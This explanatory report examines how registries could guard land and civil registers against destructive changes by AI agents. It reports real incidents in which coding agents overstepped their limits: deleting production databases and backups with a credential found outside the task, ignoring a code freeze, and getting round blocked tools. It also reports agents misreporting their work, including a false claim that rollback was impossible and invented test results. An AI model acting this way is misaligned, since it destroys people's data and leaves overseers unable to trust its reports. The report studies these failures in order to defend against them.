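# Protecting official registers from destructive actions by AI agents

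## Official registers, AI agents and what counts as a destructive change

An official register is a record that law or contract treats as the authority on some fact, such as who owns a plot of land, whether a person is alive, or how much a bank owes a customer. The body that keeps the register is a registry, and each recorded fact (an owner, a mortgage, a death, a debit) is an entry. Financial ledgers count as registers here because contracts give them much the same standing that statute gives a land register. A register differs from other databases that organisations depend on because outsiders have to go by what is in it. A buyer's solicitor or a pension office looks up the entry and acts on it, usually without checking the fact again.

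HM Land Registry, the government department that registers land in England and Wales, calls its register the "definitive and guaranteed record" of property ownership (*Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*, 2026). The register holds more than 27 million titles (a title is the registered ownership of a particular property), and the department receives about 18,000 requests a day to change it or add to it. The department's *Strategy 2025+* (2025) valued the property at nearly £9 trillion and the loans secured on it at about £1.66 trillion.

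### Entries that create rights and entries that prove facts

Some entries create the right they record. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, a buyer of registered land in England and Wales becomes its legal owner when the registry enters the buyer's name, not when the buyer signs a deed and pays. Legal ownership generally passes even if the deed later proves void, although a court or the registry may then correct the register.

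A birth record, by contrast, only proves a birth, which happens whether or not a registrar records it. If the entry disappears, the person keeps the same age, parents and nationality but must prove them another way, such as with hospital notes or witnesses. Most bank ledgers are more like birth records than land registers. The bank owes the money because the customer deposited it, and a customer with old statements can prove the debt even if the ledger is wrong.

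A false entry in a land register can transfer a right to the wrong person. A false entry in a civil record does not change who holds a right, but it can be nearly as harmful, at least for a while, because the holder can no longer prove it. For example, if a living person is recorded as dead, the pension office will stop their pension before hearing their objection.

In both cases, the person harmed may never have used the system. Someone who bought a house in 1998 and still lives there has had no reason to contact the registry since. HM Land Registry's free Property Alert service notifies account holders when someone applies to change a property's records. However, HM Land Registry counts just over 900,000 active accounts, against 27 million titles, so most owners would probably hear nothing. Official copies also spread errors beyond the register. The registry issued 19.5 million of them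 in 2025-26, and a lender holding a copy with a false entry will act on it without checking the database.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and running actions through software tools. *The age of the AI agent*, Molyneux's guide for property lawyers, distinguishes agents from chatbots on the basis that agents complete tasks.

Suppose a registry wants an agent to process mortgage discharges, which remove a lender's mortgage from the land register after the borrower has repaid the loan. A member of staff gives the model a written instruction to work through the morning's queue. The model also receives a list of tools, which are small programs for opening an application, searching the register and removing an entry. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies details such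 as the application number. An ordinary program wrapped around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then produces its next request based on all the text so far. This loop continues until the model produces a closing message or the surrounding program stops it.

To act on the register, the tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets software in. The database checks the credential and what it permits. If the credential carries write access, meaning the technical ability to add, change or remove entries, the database will carry out a mistaken command as readily as a correct one. An instruction to "process discharges only" affects what the model is likely to do but doesn't limit what it can do, which depends on the tools and the credential. The software company PocketOS learned this when an AI agent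 deleted its production database.

In conventional automation, a programmer specifies in advance which action follows which condition. An agent chooses each action as it goes, so it can handle a letter that no programmer foresaw. This also means that nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Mistakes also carry forward through the loop. If a search returns two mortgages on one title and the model picks the wrong one, it may carry out every later step correctly but on the wrong mortgage.

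### Three kinds of destructive change

A destructive change removes a true fact from the register or deprives it of effect. The command alone doesn't show whether a change is destructive, because that depends on facts outside the database. Registries routinely remove entries for legitimate reasons. HM Land Registry's *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) lists removing a deceased owner's name among the simple applications the department has fully automated. The same operation is destructive if the owner is still alive.

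Deletion is the plainest kind of destructive change. It leaves a gap that can show up as an empty search result or a drop in the number of entries. Overwriting replaces an existing value with a new one, such as one owner's name with another's. The number of entries stays the same, and unless the system keeps earlier versions, nothing in the live register shows the old value.

The third kind, a well-formed but false entry, is the hardest to catch because it has the right format and a valid reference number and is submitted under a proper credential. An example is a discharge recorded against a mortgage loan that the borrower is still repaying. The system may store the discharge as an addition and delete nothing, but the lender's mortgage no longer counts as active.

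Automatic checks do little to stop a false entry when every field is filled in correctly. HM Land Registry has been adding digital checks that catch simple errors before a lawyer submits an application, which saves a great deal of correspondence, but a false statement in the correct form can still pass. HM Land Registry's *Automation in land registration* (2021) warned that "the output can only be as trusted as the inputs" and proposed that a regulated lawyer personally confirm the facts. Fraudsters already exploit this gap, and they have every reason to fill in the form correctly. HM Land Registry says its checks helped to prevent fraudulent applications worth more than £63 million in 2025-26. An AI agent could produce the same sort of false entry without anyone intending it.

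### Technical reversal and legal reversal

Technical reversal restores the data to what it was before the wrong change, while legal reversal restores the rights people had before it. The two can differ greatly, as an invented case shows.

A homeowner owes a bank £180,000, secured by a mortgage on the house. On 1 June an agent misreads a letter about a different loan and discharges this mortgage. On 10 June the homeowner sells the house for £300,000. The buyer's solicitor searches the register, finds no mortgage, and pays the whole price to the seller. If the entry had been there, the solicitor would have made sure that £180,000 went to the bank. The buyer applies for registration, and on 20 June the bank notices the discharge.

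Someone can put the mortgage entry back in a minute. (Reloading a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole register as it stood on 1 June, would also work, but it would wipe out every entry made since then for every other property.) The legal problem is harder. If the bank gets its mortgage back, the buyer's house now secures a stranger's debt of £180,000. If it doesn't, the bank has only a personal claim against a seller who may have spent the money. The law on rectification (correction of the register) and compensation has to settle which of them should lose, because a backup can't, and one of them may well end up with money in place of the right they had.

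Before 10 June the two reversals were almost the same, because putting the entry back would have left nobody worse off. How long that remains true depends on what other people do, and it can change without any visible sign. HM Land Registry's processing times for October 2026 list mortgage removals among the applications completed automatically within minutes, while 34.5% of all changes to existing titles took more than three months. But an application that is in order protects the buyer from the day the registry receives it. A bank that checked the register in July might therefore still see the old owner's name and wrongly assume it was in time.

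### How far AI has entered registries

Software already changes land registers without anyone checking the individual entry. HM Land Registry says 29% of applications to change the register in England and Wales now go through automatically, but it does not describe this automation as AI. In 2021 it noted that New Zealand and Australia had partly or wholly automated changes of ownership.

HM Land Registry is using a language model to help build a different register, the national register of local land charges. These charges are restrictions such as tree preservation orders and planning conditions, and the department is gathering them from 331 local authorities. The department's *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026) describes a tool that extracts the charges from old council files and arranges them as structured data. The tool combines optical character recognition, which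 turns scanned pages into text, with a large language model and several purpose-built models. One person runs the material through the tool, and a separate quality team then cross-checks it.

The first council, Newham in London, took four people four weeks. The department had expected 20 people to need three months, so the work took roughly a fifteenth of the estimated labour. Every batch passed its quality assessment first time. This is a good result, but the baseline is the department's own forecast, and the announcement gives neither an error rate nor the size of the samples checked. The division of labour matters more here than the speed. The model prepares data, and people check it before it joins the register.

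Casework on the main register of titles is moving in the same direction, but more slowly. Since January 2026, staff have had an AI assistant that finds answers in the registry's practice guidance, and HM Land Registry is exploring AI document processing "across all service lines". In its Business Plan 2026+, HM Land Registry (2026) promises to automate residential mortgage applications in 2026/27 and to embed AI in core processes. In its strategy, it aims to automate many simple requests, including remortgages and straightforward sales, by 2030, and almost all of them by 2035. By then it also expects to be automating more complex cases, with experts providing quality assurance. The law firm Linklaters likewise expects complex and high-value registrations to keep needing human judgement. One obstacle to automation is that most of the register is still unstructured text, which software handles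 badly. Neither the strategy nor the business plan proposes an agent with write access.

The business plan's performance indicators are a little worrying. HM Land Registry will measure quality for applications that caseworkers complete by hand, but its headline indicator for automated ones is the share completed automatically, which rewards volume. The department tracks other figures internally and lists the integrity of its registers as a principal risk, so it may well be watching automated accuracy too.

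Other countries have gone further in some respects. In Greece, the land registry's system reads property contracts, applies the relevant legal rules and generates assessments "for approval", according to the OECD's *Cadastre* (2025). *Land registry*, by the Greek news agency AMNA, reports that heads of registry offices are piloting the tool for their legal checks. Ered.gr reports that completed cases rose from 251,000 in 2024 to 650,000 in 2025, and partly credits the AI review. But the land registry agency was also absorbing former land registry offices and their backlogs, so the rise is weak evidence of the tool's own effect.

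Dubai comes closest to letting AI write to a land register. On its new platform for property developers, AI reads identity documents and sales contracts and fills in the application, and transactions that comply with the business rules are "eligible for approval upon submission", according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Land Department launches Initial Registration to boost real estate efficiency*. If the model misreads a contract and the developer misses the error, a false entry that meets the rules could be approved immediately. The approval appears to rest on fixed rules, however, and the department does not call the system an agent, though it may before long. Fast Company Middle East's *Dubai Land Department launches AI platform to automate property registration* links the platform to a national aim of running half of government services on agentic AI within two years. Saseendran (2026),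 in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*, reports the approval of 93 AI agents for the city's government, but gives no evidence that any of them writes to a register. In Australia, Crotty (2025), in *New InfoTrack platform connects AI to government property data*, describes a service that lets companies' agents look up land title data.

There is no known documented case of a registry giving an AI agent write access to its live register, though an unpublicized one may exist. For now, evidence about what agents do with write access has to come from other kinds of system.

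### The example register

The example register used to put numbers on the safeguards is a simple, invented land register whose entries create rights, as in England and Wales. It receives 4,000 applications per working day, a little over a fifth of HM Land Registry's load, and each application leads to one entry. An agent with write access can make 1,200 entries an hour.

| Application | Per working day | Agent's time | What a wrong entry does |
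|---|---|---|---|
| Change of contact address | 3,000 | 2 h 30 min | The owner stops receiving the registry's letters |
| Mortgage discharge | 800 | 40 min | The lender loses its security |
| Transfer of ownership | 190 | 9 min 30 s | The wrong person becomes the legal owner |
| Title closure | 10 | 30 s | The whole title drops out of the live register |

A registry closes a title when, for instance, it merges two plots or a lease ends. An AI agent making one entry every three seconds would clear a day's intake of 4,000 entries in three hours and twenty minutes. If it went wrong and nobody noticed for ten minutes, staff would have 200 bad entries to find.

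Three-quarters of the work is changes of address. Most are as harmless as they look, but the registry sends its warnings to the address on record, so an owner whose address is wrong may never hear about a later false transfer.

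## How AI agents have destroyed data, and why

Programmers gave AI agents write access earlier than most other professions did, so most of the known cases of agents destroying data come from software work. The best-documented case involved PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting provider have both published accounts, which disagree in places.

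### One request that deleted a company's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS had an agent working on a routine task in its test environment, a copy of the system in which mistakes are not supposed to reach customers. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers from Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder's account, by Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

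1. The agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that the login details it was using were not the ones the system expected.
2. It set about fixing this by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a credential for that, searched for one, and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
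4. It sent a single delete request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held PocketOS's live database and also its backups, so both disappeared.

The deletion took nine seconds.

The agent didn't have to break into anything because the token gave it access to the whole account, the widest access Railway offers. Abdelwahab confirms this on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane wrote that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did have tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway is better placed to know what it offered. Still, the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists differ only in where they work, and Abdelwahab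 mentions no limit on what they can do there.

A delay would also have saved the database. Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, where deletions took effect at once. A registry that builds its checks only into the software its caseworkers use could have the same gap without knowing it.

PocketOS had given the agent written rules never to guess and not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the agent broke both rules. Crane later showed the rules file, the token and the session log to an interviewer for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*.

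When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and the list spread online as a "confession". The list is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked why it did something writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and that explanation may not match what caused the action. One of the agent's claims, that it assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment, is at least a reasonable hypothesis.

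### What PocketOS got back

Crane's account, published on 25 April, describes three months of reservations as gone because the newest backup PocketOS could reach at the time was three months old. Millions of people saw the post, and its early version of events is still repeated. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists "significant data loss".

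Railway recovered the data that weekend, as both Crane and Railway confirmed to ABC News. The restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in, according to ABC's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. PocketOS was probably without its current data for about two days and lost none of it permanently.

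This was possible because the agent's request could not destroy every copy of the data. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the request had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable, so it is a little unclear which copy Railway used. The company has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to backups.

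The recovery did not undo the disruption that came before it. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. If a land register ran for two days on a three-month-old copy, it would still list some owners who had since sold their property, and a buyer might pay one of them.

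### Instructions that no system enforced

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, forbidding any changes to the live system. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in the database blocked the command.

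Replit had no barrier between the database used for development and the live one. Its chief executive said in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025) that the company had started adding one over the weekend. The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. If Lemkin had believed it, the loss might have been permanent. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got the data back.

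On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude could not reach Dropbox's history of earlier versions.

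Renumbering pages should not require deleting a document. Permission to edit files but not delete them would have prevented this loss, though the agent could still have overwritten the notes.

### Live data mistaken for a test copy

DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering, lost its course platform on the night of 26 February 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file that lists what it has created. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one.

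When the agent, Claude Code, ran Terraform to add a new website, Terraform found no list of the existing platform's resources and began building duplicates. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls a plan to create a hundred items when five or six would have been right. He stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file across. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's list now described the live platform. The agent then proposed deleting everything on the list with a single command, as a cleaner method than removing items one by one. Grigorev thought this sensible and let the command run. It deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots, including two and a half years of students' work.

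This case casts doubt on relying on human approval. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, reviewed the command before it ran, but did not know that the list it used had changed. The same command would have been harmless a few minutes earlier.

Two safeguards were missing. The new website and the course platform shared one Terraform setup, although Claude had advised keeping them apart, and Grigorev had not turned on Amazon's deletion protection. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the founder's own account (alexeyondata), puts the saving from the shared setup at perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The loss was limited because Amazon had a snapshot that customers cannot see, which it restored after 24 hours. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev hadn't known that the snapshot existed, so the recovery owed a good deal to luck.

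The evidence for the next case is weaker. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. Cross adds that the agent had instructions to change only a test copy. The copy apparently contained a directory junction, a Windows folder that points to another folder, in this case the one with the real files. If that is right, the missing safeguard was a test copy with no link to the original. It is unclear what, if anything, limited the loss.

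That is about 470 files a second. An agent in the example register would make 34 entries in the same 103 seconds. The agent that deleted the files must have used commands that act on many files at once. A registry decides whether to give its agent such commands.

Testing safeguards can itself destroy data. In August 2026 Claude deleted a developer's 700-gigabyte home directory while the developer was testing protections against deletion. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a variable collision, in which a program uses one name for two different things.

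### What 290 public reports have in common

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing the files on their users' computers. The reports cover 13 products. Most of the reports (205) are faults that users reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws (11). The collection excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

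The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents (confirmed harm), 49 exploits (a demonstrated attack) and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated harm). To define categories for causes and effects, they first labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions as they went. Because the agent did the first labelling of nearly two-thirds of the reports, small differences between the counts deserve some caution.

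| Cause | Reports (of 290) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action by the model | 130 | Pursuing the wrong goal (76), going beyond the task (50), using a tool incorrectly (27) |
| Instructions not followed | 56 | Ignoring a rule (38), losing a rule during a long session (28) |
| Guardrail failure | 147 | Getting round a restricted tool (77), filters that miss a command's effect (52), restrictions that fit the work badly (41) |
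| User review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), approval requests that explain too little (31) |

One report can involve several causes, so the counts overlap. Some agents seem to have misread simple instructions. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code.

An agent can also lose a rule it was given at the start of a long session. When the session's text exceeds what the model can take in, the surrounding program condenses the earlier part and may leave the rule out. A better model would not help, because the rule would no longer be in the text it receives.

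Guardrail failure is the largest of the four groups. Many guardrails check only which tool or command an agent uses, not what happens to the files. An agent that could not delete a file with its built-in tool could often delete it through the shell, a text interface that runs almost any command on the computer. Filters on shell commands have the same weakness, since there are many ways to delete a file. The researchers propose YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

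In 80 of the 105 reports that involve user review, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval, so nobody reviewed its actions. The researchers attribute this to approval fatigue, since a session can produce hundreds of approval requests.

The study counts effects only for the 207 incidents and exploits. Overwriting and other faulty writes (44%) were slightly more common than deletion (39%), and leaks of passwords and other secrets made up the rest. This matters to a registry because overwriting, unlike deletion, leaves no gap to show that data has been lost.

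In reports that record how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of cases. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. The agent therefore failed to alert the user to the harm in roughly four out of five cases.

Where a report shows whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were permanent, either entirely (23%) or partly (17%). 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. The well-known cases make recovery look more likely than this. PocketOS, Lemkin, Grigorev and Baude all got their data back because, each time, a company held an earlier version that the agent had not destroyed, but many of the people in the study had no such copy.

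### What such reports cannot show

These figures don't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the sessions in which an agent could have destroyed something. If the 13 products had run ten million sessions, 158 incidents would be one in about 63,000. If they had run a hundred million, it would be one in about 630,000. Unreported incidents would raise either rate by an unknown amount. The study can't be used to rank products either. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each product and how readily they complain.

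The way people report incidents also skews the percentages. Someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to write about it, so the share of unrecoverable losses is probably too high. The study also found that, where users' awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately. The share for all harm done by agents is surely lower, because people don't report what they never discover.

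The reports concern coding work, which is their most important limit for a registry. A coding agent usually has a shell and all of its user's permissions. An agent that processes mortgage discharges could have three or four narrow tools and no shell, which would prevent many of the guardrail failures in the study. It could still get the goal or scope of a task wrong and discharge the wrong mortgage, just as a coding agent can delete the wrong folder, because these errors come from how the model interprets the task.

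The reports also contain little about well-formed false entries. The nearest known case involved a police tip, not a register entry. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which Claude had acted wrongly on government websites. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports that in one, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Detectives can check a tip before they act on it, but restoring a backup could not have corrected this one, because Claude had deleted nothing.

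### Checklist of failure patterns

A reviewer can look for most of these signs before an agent goes live, and for the others in its logs afterwards.

| Failure pattern | Sign | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets past an error by leaving its task | Soon after an error, the log shows a credential or system that the task does not need | PocketOS |
| A credential allows more than its job requires | In a trial, a token created for one job also deletes something | PocketOS |
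| A safeguard covers only the route that people use | A deletion that staff can undo on screen is immediate and final when a program requests it | PocketOS |
| A rule exists only as an instruction | A tester sends the forbidden command and the system carries it out | PocketOS, Replit |
| A rule drops out of a long session | The text the model is working from no longer contains the rule | 28 reports in Zhong and colleagues |
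| Test work can reach live data | A program in the test environment can open a live entry | Replit, DataTalks.Club, probably the September 2026 case |
| The target changes after someone has checked it | The number of items a command will affect differs from the number the task calls for | DataTalks.Club |
| The agent replaces single steps with a bulk command | One command takes the place of a series of separate ones | DataTalks.Club |
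| The agent misreads the task or widens it | The changes include an entry that the application does not name | 126 labels in Zhong and colleagues, with some overlap |
| A blocked action returns in another form | The log shows a refusal, then a different command with the same effect | 77 reports in Zhong and colleagues |
| A reviewer approves something without seeing its effect | The approval request shows a command but not the entries it will change | DataTalks.Club, 31 reports in Zhong and colleagues |
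| Backups disappear with the original | The credential that can delete the data can also delete its backups | PocketOS, DataTalks.Club |
| The agent's own report is wrong | Its closing message does not match a count taken directly from the database | Replit |

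## How land and civil registers correct entries without erasing them

Registries made wrong entries long before they used software, and the law has established rules for correcting them. These rules cover who may change an entry and on what evidence, what happens to the old entry, and who pays if the correction harms someone. They differ between land and civil registers, mostly because only a land entry can create the right it records.

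### Who may alter a land register

In England and Wales, a court can order a change to the land register, and the registrar (the head of HM Land Registry, acting through its staff) can make one without going to court. Schedule 4 of the Land Registration Act 2002 allows both to correct a mistake, bring the register up to date, or give effect to rights that a weaker class of registration had left unaffected.

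The registrar has one further ground for changing the register, to remove a superfluous entry. The official notes to the Land Registration Act 2002 connect this power with electronic conveyancing, in which lawyers outside the registry might change entries themselves. It probably needs more care than the other grounds, because whoever uses it has to judge that an entry no longer matters, and a wrong judgement removes a true fact from the register.

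None of this corrects an error in the deed itself. If a lawyer's plan mistakenly gives the buyer an extra strip of land and the registry copies the plan faithfully, the register contains no mistake, according to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 39*, because it matches the deed. Comparing the entry with the deed would therefore not reveal the error. Correcting the deed requires a court or, for some documents, a tribunal.

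Anyone who spots a mistake in the register can apply for a correction. Until January 2012, the registry took such applications only from people who had or claimed an interest in the land, but court decisions led it to drop that condition.

### Rectification and the owner in possession

An alteration counts as rectification when it corrects a mistake and also harms the title of a registered owner or of a lender with a registered mortgage. Rectification triggers the right to compensation and a special protection for owners.

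HM Land Registry illustrates the difference between rectification and plain alteration with a title that includes a large garden, although an earlier owner had sold most of the garden as a building plot. Removing the plot from the title deprives the registered owner of land, so it is likely to be rectification. If the buyer of the plot already occupies it, the same correction is a plain alteration, because the registered owner loses nothing. Straightening a boundary that had wrongly curved out towards the road is also a plain alteration, since the plan showed only the boundary's general position.

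When the registered owner is in possession of the land, neither a court nor the registrar can rectify the register against that owner without consent. They can do so only if the owner caused or substantially contributed to the mistake through fraud or lack of proper care, or if it would be unjust for some other reason to leave the mistake uncorrected. A court has used the second exception to restore the registration of an owner who failed to object when someone else applied to take over the title, but later showed that the applicant had never met the legal test.

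Where this protection does not apply, a court or registrar with the power to rectify the register must do so unless exceptional circumstances justify leaving it as it is.

Possession means physical possession, though a landlord counts as in possession through a tenant. It also covers someone who is entitled to be registered but is still waiting, which matters when applications take months.

In the invented case of the mistaken discharge, restoring the mortgage after the sale would be rectification because it would harm the buyer's title. The buyer does not appear to have lacked care, since their solicitor had searched the register. If the buyer has also moved in, the mortgage would stay off and the bank would have to claim compensation, unless a court or tribunal found this unjust for some other reason.

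If the house were empty, the bank would have a better chance of getting its mortgage back, and the buyer would be the one claiming.

Before the sale, the borrower was an owner in possession too. But a borrower who still owed £180,000 would have little reason to object to restoring the mortgage, and the exception for injustice would almost certainly apply.

### Compensation

Schedule 8 of the Land Registration Act 2002 entitles people to compensation, which the Act calls indemnity, for loss caused by rectification or by a mistake that only rectification could correct. It also covers loss from errors in official searches and copies. Claimants do not have to show that HM Land Registry or anyone else was at fault, so a lender who loses a mortgage through a software error should be in the same position as one who loses it through a clerk's error.

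Schedule 8 of the Act lets someone who bought in good faith from a forger claim compensation when the registry restores the true owner. A forged deed gives the buyer nothing, so strictly the buyer has nothing to lose. The Schedule therefore treats the buyer as if the deed had been genuine.

The bank in the invented case also has a claim. HM Land Registry's examples of when compensation may be payable include an almost identical situation, in which the registry removes a mortgage in error, the owner sells without repaying, and the debt remains outstanding.

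Two features of the scheme can leave a claimant short. If the registry leaves a mistake uncorrected, compensation for the lost land cannot exceed its value when the mistake was made, plus simple interest at one percentage point above the Bank of England's base rate. Say a house was worth £250,000 at the time of the mistake and £400,000 ten years later, when the owner discovers the loss. If interest ran for the whole ten years at an average of 4%, it would add £100,000. The owner would receive £350,000 and could not buy the same house back. (When the registry does correct the mistake, the person who loses the land gets up to its value just before the correction, which is more generous in a rising market.)

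The registry pays nothing for an uncorrected mistake until someone has decided whether to correct it. Claimants have six years to go to court from when they knew, or should have known, of the claim. Their own carelessness can reduce the payment or rule it out.

In 2025-26 HM Land Registry paid £2,441,709 on 775 claims, up from £1,623,932 on 745 claims the year before. The table gives amounts to the nearest £10,000.

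| Reason for the claim | Claims paid | Amount, including costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forgery | 5 | £930,000 |
| Errors in register entries, or omissions from them | 80 | £910,000 |
| Wrong extent of a title | 77 | £360,000 |
| Lost documents and administrative errors | 252 | £120,000 |
| Errors in filed extracts | 341 | £80,000 |
| Errors in searches, copies and other plans | 20 | £30,000 |

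Most of the claims were small, but five frauds accounted for 38% of the money paid out. The largest single payment, £580,183, was for a forged transfer of a whole title. The registry can pursue the fraudster for what it has paid, but it recovered only £112,192 in the year.

The total is about half of one percent of the registry's fee income, which suggests that serious mistakes are rare. But it does not measure how many mistakes were made that year, because some payments relate to errors made years ago and people do not claim for losses they have not discovered. The registry settled the paid claims for about 42% of their maximum recorded value. It describes the difference as a saving, but the accounts do not show how much of that difference was exaggerated by claimants and how much was real loss that nobody covered.

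A fund of this size suits mistakes made one at a time. In the example register, an agent could wrongly discharge 200 mortgages in ten minutes. At £180,000 each, that would put £36 million of security at risk, nearly 15 times what HM Land Registry paid out in the whole year. Most of those mistakes would cost little if staff reversed them before anyone sold the properties or borrowed against them, so finding them quickly would matter far more than the size of the fund.

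### How a Torrens register treats a forged deed

The Torrens system, used in many countries including Australia and New Zealand, gives even more weight to the register. A person who registers a right honestly generally keeps it, even if the deed behind it was forged.

The leading case is *Frazer v Walker*, which the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, decided in 1967. A wife had forged her husband's signature on a mortgage of their property. The lenders, unaware of the forgery, registered the mortgage and later sold the property, and the husband lost his share.

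New Zealand has since softened the rule. Under its Land Transfer Act 2017, a court can cancel a registration if leaving it in place would be manifestly unjust. Still, a victim tends to have less time to seek recovery of the land itself in a Torrens system than in England and Wales, where the registrar can correct a forged transfer as a mistake, subject to the protection for owners in possession. A registry that sets up an agent needs to know which rule applies, because the law determines how long a wrong entry stays reversible.

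### Earlier editions of a title

Once the registry has removed an entry, the current edition of the title no longer shows it, but earlier editions still do. Rule 144 of the Land Registration Rules 2003 lets anyone apply for a copy of a title, including a closed one, as it stood at the end of a particular day. In the invented case, the bank could ask for the edition of 31 May and receive a paper copy that still showed its mortgage.

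An applicant can also ask for every edition from a given day. This is useful when someone makes a wrong entry in the morning and reverses it in the afternoon, because the day's last edition would show neither change.

The rule gives a right to a copy of an old edition only if the registrar is keeping that edition in electronic form, and does not itself require the registrar to keep one. The old editions could therefore disappear along with the entry, as PocketOS's backups did with its database.

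An old edition also shows what the register contained but not whether the entries were right. Deciding that usually requires the deed. HM Land Registry has no duty to keep original documents and often destroys them after making an electronic copy. This can cause difficulty in a forgery case, where the applicant has to prove the forgery and often needs a handwriting expert's report.

### Notices, alerts and restrictions

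Because someone seeking a correction may receive money instead of the land, registries also try to stop wrong changes before they take effect. When someone applies to rectify the register, HM Land Registry normally notifies the owners and lenders the change would affect. They have until noon on the 15th working day to respond. If nobody responds, the registry may complete the application.

An objection stops a proposed correction unless the objection is groundless. If the parties can't agree, the registrar has to refer the dispute to a tribunal, so the body that may have made the mistake doesn't decide whether to correct it.

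The notice period protects people against wrong corrections, but it also delays right ones. If the bank in the invented case had applied on 1 June, the day of the mistaken discharge, a full notice period would have run until about 22 June, but the house changed hands on 10 June. The pending application might have warned the buyer's solicitor, but the mortgage would not yet have been back on the register.

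For ordinary applications, owners who have signed up can rely on the Property Alert service. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) describes how the owners of a bungalow received an alert about an application to transfer it at a stated value of £360,000, well below the average for the area. When the owners visited, they found that someone had changed the locks and put up a For Sale sign. They contacted the registry, which cancelled the application. In another case, the registry cancelled an application to register a £200,000 mortgage after the owner, who lived elsewhere, denied applying for one.

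Both frauds failed because there was time between the application and the entry. HM Land Registry now registers nearly half of all applications within a week. That speed is good for honest buyers, but an owner who goes away for a fortnight could come home to an alert about a change that has already happened. When a change goes through automatically in minutes, an alert comes too late to prevent it.

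A restriction is an entry on the title that prevents the registry from registering certain changes until someone meets a condition. It does not, by contrast, depend on anyone reading a message. An owner worried about fraud can apply for restriction LL, which prevents the registry from registering a sale or new mortgage by the owner unless a conveyancer (a lawyer or other professional who handles property transfers) certifies that the person who signed the deed is the registered owner.

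The certificate requirement is recorded on the title, so it applies to every application of that type, whoever submits it. Its protection is narrow, however. A clever impostor might deceive the conveyancer too. The certificate also concerns the owner's identity, so it would not prevent a mistaken mortgage discharge, which comes from the lender's side.

HM Land Registry identified 86 fraudulent applications among the 4,429,092 it received in 2024-25, or about one in 51,500. The following year it prevented 63 fraudulent registrations. These figures cover only detected frauds. Some get through, such as the forged transfer that cost £580,183.

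### Corrections in the margin

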